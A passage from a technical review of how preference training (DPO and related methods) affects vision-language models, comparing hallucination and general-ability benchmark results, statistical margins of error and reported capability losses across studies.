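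The closest vision-language evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used ordinary DPO as a baseline for their own method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Averaged over five runs, the model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, rose from 70.2 to 71.1, and its score on MMBench, a broad test of perception and reasoning, stayed at 84.9. Supervised fine-tuning did better on both tests, at 71.8 and 86.2, but DPO caused no loss on either. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is ten times the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B and was far more capable before preference training, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from those of the choice of training data.

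## Choosing the tests before training

Preference training can raise one score and lower another, so a developer who picks the tests afterwards can usually find a few with higher scores. It is safer to write down the tests before training, along with everything else that affects the scores: the prompts, the maximum answer length, the method for choosing each next token, the scoring program and the version of any judge model. The developer can then run every test on the starting model and the trained model under the same conditions. Hallucination and general ability each need several tests. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), for example, separately reports results on four hallucination benchmarks and four general ones.

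### Tests of hallucination

CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), is the oldest measure still in wide use. The model describes photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have outlined objects of 80 kinds and written captions. A program checks the objects mentioned in each description against the outlines and captions, and produces two scores, both of which are better when lower. The instance score is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture. The sentence score, despite its name, is the share of whole descriptions that mention at least one such object.

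CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked five models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second wording made LLaVA's answers about 40% longer and raised its sentence score from 32.7% to 62.7%. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, but with a fixed prompt and a cap of 512 tokens. Object HalBench applies the same two measures to MSCOCO photographs, and Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, used eight prompts to make the result depend less on any one wording.

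Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, went beyond MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object. Their test has 1,004 images with labels for 337 kinds, and its prompt is "Describe this image." If $M$ is the set of objects the description mentions and $A$ is the set that annotators found in the image, then

$$\text{CHAIR}=1-\frac{|M\cap A|}{|M|},\qquad \text{Cover}=\frac{|M\cap A|}{|A|}.$$

Cover is the share of objects present in the image that the description mentions. Hal is the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely hallucinations. The extraction program makes some mistakes, such as treating the colour orange as a fruit or counting the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate object. AMBER also has 14,216 yes/no questions about whether objects exist, what they are like and whether they touch.

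Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the problems with CHAIR. It consists entirely of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of them name an object that is present. The other half name absent objects, which are drawn at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), the full version has 27,000 questions. It uses 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image for each of the three methods of choosing absent objects.

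The usual summary score for POPE is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 67%, and one that always answers "no" gets zero. AMBER instead computes F1 on "no" answers, and all 4,924 of its existence questions name absent objects. A model that only becomes more likely to answer "no" can therefore score higher on AMBER and lower on POPE.

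This may have happened to HALVA, a version of LLaVA-1.5 trained against hallucinated phrases in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025). The 7-billion-parameter version's F1 at the default setting rose from 74.7 to 83.4 on AMBER but fell from 85.9 to 84.8 on POPE. The share of "yes" answers should be reported with both scores.

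HallusionBench has 1,129 yes/no questions about optical illusions, charts and similar images, some of which people edited to change the correct answer. It measures overall accuracy and bias toward "yes", and has stricter scores that give credit only when a model answers every question in a related group correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 47.1% of the questions right but only 10.7% of the question pairs, so much of its overall accuracy is probably luck or habit.

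MMHal-Bench is the only one of these tests with varied open questions. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA-RLHF, describes 96 of them, covering eight question types and twelve topics. GPT-4 compares each answer with a human reference answer and a list of objects, and rates it from 0 to 6. In the original version, GPT-4 does not see the image. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports that a manual check of frequent wins and losses disagreed with the score in about 20% of cases. Some hallucinations had passed as correct, and some valid answers had counted as hallucinations. The study then used a newer judge, GPT-4o, and gave it the image. In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 only to rate how informative the answers were and had people look for the hallucinations.

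### Tests of general ability

The general tests differ in what they cover and also in how the model has to answer.

| Test | Task | Questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Short questions about objects, their properties and their relations | 12,578 in the usual split | Exact match |
| SEED-Bench | Multiple choice about scenes, counts, positions and text | 14,232 about still images | Accuracy |
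| MME | Yes/no questions in 14 subtasks, two per image | 2,374 | Percentage of questions right plus percentage of images with both right, up to 200 per subtask |
| MMMU | College-level problems with diagrams, charts and other images | 900 in the validation set | Accuracy |
| MMStar | Multiple choice, filtered to remove questions answerable without the image | 1,500 | Accuracy |
| MM-Vet | Open questions that combine skills such as reading and arithmetic | 218 | GPT-4 marks each answer from 0 to 1 |
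| TextVQA | Questions about text in photographs | 5,000 in the validation set | Agreement with ten human answers |
| OCRBench | Reading signs, documents, handwriting and formulas | 1,000 | Number of correct answers |
| LLaVA-Bench | Conversation, detailed description and reasoning | 60 in the "in the wild" version | GPT-4's marks as a percentage of those for a reference answer |

Most hallucination preference pairs concern photographs of everyday scenes, so testing only on GQA, SEED-Bench and MME could easily miss damage to document reading or mathematics. The answer format also matters because MME and POPE both use yes/no questions, so a change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" affects both scores even if its visual perception is unchanged.

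Text-only tests belong in the set because preference training often changes the language model directly. Sarkar and colleagues, for instance, froze the image encoder and the connector and trained only the language model. Three established tests cover different text abilities: MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school math problems, and IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

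Several of the image tests are becoming outdated. Sarkar and colleagues list a POPE score of 85.6 for GPT-4o, slightly below the 85.9 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, although GPT-4o is far ahead on HallusionBench. POPE can still show whether a model has become worse at simple questions, but it no longer separates strong models. NaturalBench (2024) is harder to pass by guessing. It combines two images with two questions whose answers differ between the images, and a model gets full credit only if all four answers are right. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, report a NaturalBench score of 12.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MMMU-Pro (2024) has up to ten options per question and puts some questions inside the image, and OCRBench v2 (2025) expands the reading test to 10,000 questions.

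A test can also be too hard. ZeroBench (2025) has 100 questions, and every model in its initial evaluation scored zero. A model that starts at zero cannot score lower, so such a test cannot show whether preference training has harmed a small open model. The best choice is a test on which the starting model scores well above chance and well below the maximum.

### How a model can score better by saying less

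Suppose each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being hallucinated. A description with ten objects then contains at least one hallucination with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. If the model mentions only five objects, the probability falls to 23%, so CHAIR's sentence score nearly halves even though the model is no more accurate about any object.

The instance score would stay at 5% in this example, but in practice it tends to fall too. In the four models that Wang and colleagues examined, hallucinated objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts of descriptions. Cutting the descriptions short lowered both Hal and coverage. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that the context of a long answer causes the hallucinations, rather than the length itself, but a shorter answer scores better either way.

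*Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) used this deliberately. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes a model for stopping wherever the reference caption continues, even if the model has already described everything it can make out. Yue and colleagues removed that penalty by leaving the end-of-sequence token, EOS, out of the probabilities at those positions. The method uses no preference pairs, so it shows clearly how shorter answers affect the scores. The table combines their results with those of Sarkar and colleagues. All four models are LLaVA-1.5-7B or versions of it.

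| Model | Caption length | CHAIR sentence score | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 | 50.0% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| EOS | 79.7 | 40.2% | 22.7% | 49.1% |
| HA-DPO | 91.0 | 38.2% | 30.9% | 49.8% |
| HALVA | 92.2 | 41.4% | 32.2% | 53.0% |

Neither paper gives the unit of length. It is probably words, because Yue and colleagues shorten captions by a percentage of words in one comparison, and their sample captions from the starting model are roughly 90 words long.

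HALVA has the worst CHAIR score of the three trained models, but it is the only one that mentions more of what is in the picture than the starting model did. EOS hallucinates least on AMBER but has lost almost two points of coverage. Yue and colleagues consider this a good trade. Of the 337 objects that disappeared from their captions, 244 (72%) were hallucinated, compared with 15% of all the objects the starting model mentioned. The other 93 were real, and their loss matters to a user who needs a full description. EOS also lost accuracy on some general tests, which coverage does not measure.

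A simple control is to cut the starting model's captions to the length of the trained model's and score them again. Yue and colleagues did something close to this. They cut captions by various amounts and plotted hallucination against the share of real objects mentioned. Their models hallucinated less than the shortened captions did when both mentioned a similar share of real objects, so brevity does not explain the whole improvement.

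An automatic score for object hallucination can also mislead about how often a model hallucinates overall. The RLHF-V paper compared LLaVA-1.5 (apparently the version with 13 billion parameters) with LRV, an open model from 2023 whose answers tend to be short. On Object HalBench, LRV hallucinated in 32.3% of its responses and LLaVA-1.5 in 46.3%. But when people examined 146 answers of various kinds from each model, they found hallucinations in 82.9% of LRV's and 61.0% of LLaVA-1.5's. GPT-4 also scored LRV much lower for detailed description, at 47.3 against 75.5.

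### When a judge model and an answer key disagree

Wadhawan and colleagues tested the public version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on RLAIF-V data. Its LLaVA-Bench score, which GPT-4 assigns, rose from 64.8 to 73.1. That result alone would suggest the training had succeeded, but the model's POPE score fell from 85.9 to 78.9.

On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 grades a long answer using a text description of the image and a reference answer. It can give a higher score to a fuller or better organised answer, and it may miss an error about something the description leaves out. If another model chose the preferred answers in the training data, the pairs may also have taught the style that GPT-4 scores highly. Style earns no credit on POPE, which scores only whether the model answers "yes" or "no".

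Greater caution alone could produce a fall of this size. Yue and colleagues measured 94.0% precision and 79.1% recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. If training raised precision to 98% and cut recall to 66%, F1 would drop to 78.9. Wadhawan and colleagues report only the overall score, so other explanations are possible.

For this reason, judge scores and answer-key scores should stay in separate columns, since averaging them would hide the conflict. The judge should be given the image, and a person should check a sample of its verdicts. Answer length is also worth recording, in case the judge gives longer answers higher scores just for their length.

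### How large a difference has to be

A benchmark is a sample of possible questions, and a small sample gives a noisy score. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The next table uses this formula to estimate the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models that both score about as well as LLaVA-1.5-7B, as if each had answered a separate set of questions.

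| Test | Questions or images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench | 60 | 65.4 | ±17 points |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 96 | 54% | ±14 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 31.1 | ±9 |
| CHAIR, sentence score | 500 | 50.0% | ±6 |
| MMMU | 900 | 35.4% | ±4 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | 32.6% | ±3 |
| TextVQA | 5,000 | 58.2% | ±1.9 |
| SEED-Bench, images | 14,232 | 66.2% | ±1.1 |

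The margins for LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet are too wide, because the formula assumes every answer is either right or wrong, while GPT-4 gives partial marks. Even so, the 8.3-point rise after training on RLAIF-V data is much less certain than it looks.

On TextVQA, for example, Sarkar and colleagues report 58.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 56.7% for HA-DPO, and call the 1.5-point fall statistically significant. Their calculation uses only the standard error of the first score, 0.70 points, so any fall larger than $1.96\times0.70=1.37$ points counts as significant. If the error in the second score is included too, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.70^2+0.70^2}=0.99$ points, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from −0.4 to 3.4 points, which includes zero.

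That interval is wider than it needs to be, because both models answered the same 5,000 questions. Only the questions on which they differ carry information about the change. If the starting model alone is right on $b$ questions and the trained model alone on $c$, the fall is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

Suppose that $b=290$ and $c=215$. These counts are invented and ignore TextVQA's partial credit. The fall is still 1.5 points, but the standard error is now 0.45 and the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4. The fall may well be real, but the published averages are not enough to tell, so a developer should save every answer from both models.

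The bootstrap can also give an interval for the difference between two models on scores such as F1 or coverage, where the interval has no simple formula. A program draws images at random from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original, and computes the difference between the models on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Drawing whole images rather than single questions matters for tests like AMBER, which has about 14 yes/no questions per image, because a model that misreads an image may get several questions about it wrong. Wadhawan and colleagues use bootstrap intervals to mark which of their gains are significant.

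None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Sarkar and colleagues evaluated each model three times, but that measures only how much the answers or GPT-4's marks vary for one trained model. Yue and colleagues report single runs. Qiu and colleagues trained with three random seeds and found little variation, but they tracked the reward on held-out pairs rather than benchmark scores. Three runs are much better than one but still leave a wide interval. If they produce falls of 0.8, 1.5 and 2.2 points, the 95% interval for the average fall is −0.2 to 3.2 points.

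The developer also has to decide in advance how large a fall would matter, which depends on how the model will be used. If the limit is one point, a model passes only when the whole confidence interval for the fall lies below one point. Finding no significant fall is not enough, because almost no fall would be significant on a 60-question test. When two models differ on 10% of the questions, a margin of ±1 point requires about 3,800 questions. OCRBench has 1,000, which gives a margin of about ±2 points, so pooling it with another reading test would help.

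Running many tests creates the opposite problem, because a difference can appear by chance. With 15 independent tests and no real change in the model, the probability that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 54%. Naming a few main tests beforehand, or requiring stronger evidence from each, keeps a single chance result from deciding the conclusion.

Differences in test procedure can outweigh all of this. Wadhawan and colleagues report a POPE score of 83.5 for HA-DPO, while Sarkar and colleagues report 86.9. Both papers report 85.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so training on the HA-DPO pairs appears to lower the score in one paper and raise it in the other.

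## How much ability earlier models lost

Reported losses range from nothing measurable to 17 points on a single test, partly because researchers made the comparison in different ways. The most informative comparisons are between copies of one model trained in the same way on different datasets, so that mainly the data differ. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for five existing datasets. Wadhawan and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues each ran models released by other groups through the same tests, which removes differences in testing but not in training. Qiu and colleagues used ordinary DPO as a baseline for their own method. The weakest evidence comes from developers who tested the general ability of their own models, as in the work of Wu and colleagues and, more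 recently, *PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

Each of the six papers also proposes its own method or dataset and uses other groups' results as the baselines to beat, so the researchers had little reason to look for the settings at which a rival's training does the least harm.

The table gives scores before and after training. MME here means its ten perception subtasks, with a maximum of 2,000 points.

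| Source | Starting model and training | Lower | Higher or level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, RLAIF-V data | MM-Vet 63.1 to 58.2 | MMMU 53.8 to 53.8, OCRBench 86.2 to 86.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, RLHF-V data | MM-Vet 63.1 to 60.4, MMMU 53.8 to 52.9 | OCRBench 86.2 to 86.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback data | POPE 84.8 to 74.8 | MM-Vet 29.2 to 32.8 |
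| Wadhawan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, released RLAIF-V model | POPE 85.9 to 78.9, MMMU 35.4 to 34.2 | LLaVA-Bench 64.8 to 73.1 |
| Wadhawan and colleagues | Released LLaVA-RLHF 7B, compared with LLaVA-1.5-7B | MMMU 35.4 to 28.0, SEED-Bench 66.2 to 55.7 | None of ten tests |
| Sarkar and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, released HA-DPO model | TextVQA 58.3 to 56.7, VQAv2 78.5 to 77.6 | LLaVA-Bench 65.4 to 66.2 |
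| Sarkar and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, released EOS model | TextVQA 58.3 to 55.2, MME 1,511 to 1,424 | LLaVA-Bench 65.4 to 65.8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, released BPO weights, 180,000 pairs | GQA 62.0 to 45.3, SEED-Bench 66.1 to 57.8 | LLaVA-Bench 63.8 to 70.5 |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B, BPO data, 180,000 pairs | GQA 63.0 to 60.9, SEED-Bench 67.5 to 53.5 | LLaVA-Bench 71.2 to 74.1 |
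| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback, 10,000 pairs | SEED-Bench 66.1 to 63.5, MME 1,511 to 1,369 | LLaVA-Bench 63.8 to 72.1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-RLHF data, 10,000 pairs | SEED-Bench 66.1 to 64.5, MME 1,511 to 1,416 | LLaVA-Bench 63.8 to 68.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, own method (EMPO) | MME 1,497 to 1,390 | LLaVA-Bench 60.6 to 69.3 |
| Feng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, own method (PEA-DPO) | MMMU test set 35.3 to 33.4 | MMStar 30.3 to 32.8 |

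### One protocol, five datasets

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a 2024 model from Alibaba, with DPO for one epoch on each dataset. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and Topic-Overwrite datasets target hallucination. Topic-Overwrite breaks an answer into topics and overwrites the faulty parts. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers from 12 models for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. MMPR has three million pairs and mainly targets step-by-step reasoning.

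Scores on MM-Vet, the test of open questions that combine several skills, fell with all five datasets, from 63.1 to 58.2 with RLAIF-V, 60.0 with Topic-Overwrite, 60.4 with RLHF-V, 60.6 with VLFeedback and 61.7 with MMPR. Most other general scores changed little, with MMMU staying within a point of its starting score and OCRBench within half a point. The exceptions were MMStar, which fell from 60.7 to 58.5 with MMPR, and LLaVA-Bench, which rose by 2 to 7 points with every dataset except RLHF-V.

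The drop in all five MM-Vet comparisons is weaker evidence of lost ability than it seems. The margin of error for a difference between two scores on this test is up to ±9 points. All five comparisons also use the same single measurement of the starting model, so if that score was high by chance, every trained model would appear to have lost ability. Measured against Alibaba's own figure of 62.0 for Qwen2-VL-7B, the drops range from 0.3 to 3.8 points. A small loss on MM-Vet is likely, but its size is uncertain.

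Training on the three hallucination datasets also did little to reduce hallucination. It raised HallusionBench and POPE scores by at most 0.3 points each, and the MMHal-Bench score fell from 3.6 to 3.5 or 3.4. The small losses in general ability may therefore only mean that this training changed Qwen2-VL-7B very little. The protocol also holds the method constant, but one epoch gives a very different number of updates on RLHF-V, which has at most 5,733 samples, than on MMPR.

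Wang and colleagues repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with four of the datasets. RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and Topic-Overwrite again made little difference. MMMU and MMStar rose slightly with all three, and the largest fall on any test was 1.3 points, on HallusionBench. VLFeedback cut the POPE score by 10 points, far more than sampling error could explain, but raised HallusionBench from 25.9 to 32.0 (an average that includes its stricter scores). LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too often. If VLFeedback raised the model's threshold for saying "yes" without impairing its visual ability, the model would do better on HallusionBench but miss more of the objects that are present in POPE's images.

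Qiu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLFeedback, but with only 10,000 pairs from a dataset of about 80,000 responses. Their model's POPE score fell from 85.8 to 84.6. If the other group used the whole dataset, the amount of training could explain much of the difference, though the two groups' settings also differed in other ways.

### Re-tests of released models

Wadhawan and colleagues tested six released 7-billion-parameter models on ten benchmarks. The models were HA-DPO, POVID, RLAIF-V, LLaVA-RLHF, SIMA and CSR. SIMA and CSR were trained on pairs built from their own answers. The benchmarks included CV-Bench, which covers counting and spatial relations, ConTextual, which covers reasoning about text in images, and MathVista, which covers mathematics with pictures.

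The RLAIF-V model scored below LLaVA-1.5-7B on six of the ten tests. Its largest fall by far was 7 points on POPE, while CV-Bench dropped from 62.1 to 59.8, ConTextual from 16.8 to 14.1 and MMMU from 35.4 to 34.2. The HA-DPO model lost 2.6 points on ConTextual, 2.4 on POPE and 1.6 on SEED-Bench, the last of which exceeds that test's ±1.1 margin. SIMA's largest fall was 2.0 points and CSR's was 1.0. POVID scored higher than the starting model on all ten tests, mostly by less than a point, so this kind of training can avoid a loss, at least on these tests.

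Training on RLAIF-V data affected POPE scores differently in different models. Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on it for one epoch with LoRA, and the model's score rose slightly, from 84.8 to 85.4. The released RLAIF-V model, which its developers trained over several rounds, lost 7 points. It also hallucinates much less than LLaVA-1.5-7B. On Object HalBench, Wu and colleagues quote a figure of 8.5% for the share of its descriptions that contain a hallucinated object, and Feng and colleagues quote 16.0%. Both groups put LLaVA-1.5-7B above 50%.

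The size of the change may matter more than the source of the pairs. Among three of the released models, those that cut hallucination most also lost most on POPE:

| Model | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | Change in POPE |
|---|---|---|
| POVID | 48.1% | +0.1 |
| HA-DPO | 39.9% | −2.4 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.0% | −7.0 |

The first column comes from the comparison by Feng and colleagues, where the figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B is 53.6%, and the second from Wadhawan and colleagues. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and the HA-DPO entry is uncertain because Sarkar and colleagues measured a rise on POPE for the same model. But a claim of preserved ability means more when hallucination has fallen a lot, because a model that has barely changed has had little chance to lose ability.

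### The LLaVA-RLHF model probably had a different starting point

LLaVA-RLHF, which Wadhawan and colleagues list as Fact-RLHF, had the worst results in the re-tests. The 7-billion-parameter version scored below LLaVA-1.5-7B on all ten benchmarks. Its score was 35.1 on CV-Bench, compared with 62.1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 55.7 on SEED-Bench, compared with 66.2. Sarkar and colleagues measured an MME score of 1,190, compared with 1,511 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

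These gaps are weak evidence of the effect of preference training, because LLaVA-RLHF almost certainly did not start from LLaVA-1.5. Its paper appeared in September 2023, shortly before LLaVA-1.5 was released. The more natural starting point is LLaVA-SFT, a model from the same project that Sarkar and colleagues also list, which had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. On MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-SFT scores 1.76 at 7 billion parameters and LLaVA-RLHF scores 2.05, while LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 2.11. Comparing LLaVA-RLHF with LLaVA-1.5 therefore mixes the effect of reinforcement learning with the difference between two fine-tuning recipes.

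The format of the tests probably adds to the gap. LLaVA-RLHF scores 28.0 on MMMU at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, close to chance on questions that mostly have four options. Yet the 13-billion version slightly beats LLaVA-1.5-13B on MM-Vet (37.0 against 36.7), which allows free-form answers. These results are better explained by difficulty with the multiple-choice format than by a loss of underlying knowledge.

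Qiu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the same human preferences by using them to train LLaVA-1.5-7B itself. Its SEED-Bench score fell by 1.6 points instead of 10.5, and its GQA score fell by 1.3. The comparison is inexact because their run used DPO and the original project used reinforcement learning, but the result makes it unlikely that the preference data caused most of the gap.

### HA-DPO and EOS

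Sarkar and colleagues re-tested HA-DPO and EOS, both built on LLaVA-1.5-7B, on five general benchmarks and tested which drops in score were statistically significant. They accounted for the error in only one of the two scores being compared, so HA-DPO's drop on TextVQA, one of the two they marked as significant for that model, remains in doubt.

The other losses are larger than their margins of error. The analysis uses 107,394 questions from VQAv2, a test of short questions about photographs, which is enough to detect even a small change. Both models fell from 78.5 to 77.6, a loss of 0.9 points with a margin of about ±0.35 when the errors of both scores are included. On TextVQA, EOS lost 3.0 points with a margin of ±1.9 (taking LLaVA-1.5-7B's score as 58.2, the figure in the significance calculation). On MME, it lost the equivalent of 4.3 percentage points, with a rough margin of ±2.7. A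 user would hardly notice the VQAv2 loss, but the EOS losses on reading (TextVQA) and perception (MME) are more serious.

EOS, which shortens descriptions without using preference pairs, lost more than HA-DPO did on both TextVQA and MME. Any further training that makes answers shorter or more cautious may therefore cause some of the damage that researchers attribute to preference training.

Sarkar and colleagues also reported separate scores for four MME subtasks that bear on hallucination. Both models kept the starting model's score of 190 out of 200 on whether an object exists. Counting fell from 155 to 133 with HA-DPO and to 138 with EOS. Colour fell from 170 to 158 with HA-DPO and to 160 with EOS. Position fell from 133 to 118 with EOS but rose slightly with HA-DPO. Each subtask has only 60 questions, and about five more wrong answers could account for HA-DPO's drop in counting. The scores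 therefore suggest, at most, that a model can get worse at counting objects without getting worse at recognising whether they exist.

### Ordinary DPO on LLaVA-1.5

Among results with no obvious mismatch in the starting model, the DPO baselines of Qiu and colleagues show the largest losses. These baselines were trained on BPO, a 2024 collection of 180,000 preference pairs. The rejected answers came either from a model answering with a weakened image or from a language model inserting errors.

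At 7 billion parameters, scores fell by 16.7 points on GQA and 8.3 on SEED-Bench. At 13 billion, they fell by only 2.1 points on GQA but by 14.0 on SEED-Bench. This difference may not come from model size, because Qiu and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter model's weights from BPO's developers but appear to have trained the 13-billion-parameter model themselves.

They also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B themselves on reduced versions of the dataset, leaving out the pairs whose two answers were easiest to tell apart. These runs resemble the 13-billion result more than they resemble the released weights:

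| Model | Who trained it | Share of BPO data | Change in GQA | Change in SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | BPO's developers | 100% | −16.7 | −8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qiu and colleagues | 90% | −8.6 | −15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qiu and colleagues | 75% | −8.7 | −15.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qiu and colleagues | 50% | −5.7 | −13.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Qiu and colleagues | 100% | −2.1 | −14.0 |

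Which test suffers evidently depends on the details of the training. If the model had only become worse at interpreting images, its GQA and SEED-Bench scores should fall together, since both tests use questions about everyday scenes. But GQA requires an exact short answer, while SEED-Bench requires a choice among options. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can fail either test even when it has the right answer.

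Other scores fit this explanation. LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 grades free answers, rose in both models trained on the full dataset. AMBER coverage rose from 51.0% to 58.4% at 7 billion parameters and from 52.4% to 61.9% at 13 billion, so the models named more of what was in the picture. However, the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's descriptions with a hallucination also rose, from 33.9% to 45.7%, even though the pairs were meant to reduce hallucination. These scores don't prove that format explains the falls, because only checking the individual answers could show how many of the failures are correct answers in the wrong form.

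Models trained on smaller datasets lost less on GQA and SEED-Bench. With 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, GQA fell by 2.2 points and SEED-Bench by 2.6. With 10,000 LLaVA-RLHF pairs, they fell by 1.3 and 1.6. The BPO dataset is 18 times as large, but it also differs in who wrote the answers and in the kinds of errors in the rejected ones, so these results cannot isolate the effect of size. Most of the SEED-Bench loss remained when the BPO data was halved, which suggests that the number of pairs only partly explains the larger loss.

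Training on a small dataset did not prevent losses on MME. The score fell by 142 points with VLFeedback and 95 with LLaVA-RLHF, compared with 101 for the released BPO weights. Because MME scores yes/no questions in pairs, a modest shift in how readily the model answers "yes" can lower the score by many points.

### When developers call ability "maintained"

Wu and colleagues tested their own method, EMPO, on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's MME score fell 7.1%, from 1,497 to 1,390. They call this drop slight and conclude that the model keeps its general understanding, noting that ordinary DPO lowered the score by 9.4%. They also report gains of 14.4% on LLaVA-Bench and 1.8% on MME's cognition subtasks.

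That conclusion gives the most weight to the less certain results. The LLaVA-Bench gain of 8.7 points comes from 60 questions and has a margin of error of up to ±17 points. MME perception has 2,114 questions, and if its score is treated as a simple percentage, it fell 5.3 points with a margin of roughly ±2.7. The best-supported change in general ability is therefore a loss. EMPO lost less than ordinary DPO, but only by 33 MME points, and each result comes from a single reported score.

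Feng and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with PEA-DPO gained 2.5 points on MMStar, 2.8 on AI2D (questions about science diagrams) and 4.2 on LLaVA-Bench. Its MMMU score fell by 1.3 points on the validation set and 1.9 on the test set. They call the MMMU performance comparable and say general ability was preserved or even slightly improved.

The MMMU test set has 10,500 questions, which gives a margin of error of about ±1.3 points, so the 1.9-point fall is probably real. The gain on MMStar is within its margin of ±3 points, while the gain on AI2D, which has about 3,000 questions, just exceeds its margin. Overall, the model seems to have become slightly better at diagrams and slightly worse at college-level problems. Its descriptions also became less complete, with AMBER coverage falling from 51.0% to 46.7%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this happened because the model became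 more conservative.

Their 13-billion-parameter results understate this cost. They report that coverage fell from 51.0% to 50.0%, but all four AMBER scores listed for LLaVA-1.5-13B are identical to those for the 7-billion-parameter model, which looks like a copying error. Sarkar and colleagues measured the 13-billion-parameter model's coverage at 51.9% and Qiu and colleagues at 52.4%, so the real fall is probably about two points.

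### Which skills suffer most

Scores fell most on GQA, SEED-Bench, POPE and MME, which ask questions about ordinary photographs and require answers in a fixed form. MathVista scores changed by less than half a point in the RLAIF-V, HA-DPO and CSR models and by half a point in POVID. MMMU scores changed by about a point or less in most comparisons. This pattern is a little surprising, because the preference pairs also mostly concern ordinary photographs, and damage to distant skills such as mathematics would have been easier to predict. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B scores only 30% on MathVista and 35% on MMMU, so its scores on both tests have little room to fall.

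Preference training had mixed effects on reading text in images. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 1.6 points on TextVQA with HA-DPO and 3.1 with EOS, and it lost more than two points on ConTextual with either HA-DPO or RLAIF-V. Qwen2-VL-7B, which was much better at reading text to begin with, kept its OCRBench score with all five datasets. It is unclear whether the better model or the gentler training made the difference. Wadhawan and colleagues gave both models the same training, on their own dataset, but neither lost ability on ConTextual, so there was no loss to compare. Scores rose from 16.8 to 20.6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 39.7 to 43.9 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

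Scores on LLaVA-Bench, which tests free conversation, rose in most comparisons, including several where other tests fell sharply. The largest exceptions were LLaVA-RLHF and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a 2024 model that fell from 80.0 to 72.9 when Qiu and colleagues trained it with ordinary DPO. Some of the gains may come from style, which the GPT-4 judge can reward. MM-Vet is also graded by GPT-4, but its questions have specific answers, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored lower on it after preference training.

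The benchmarks in these six comparisons all involve images, so they don't show whether preference training weakened the language model's ability to solve math problems, write code or follow instructions when no image is given.

### Newer and larger models

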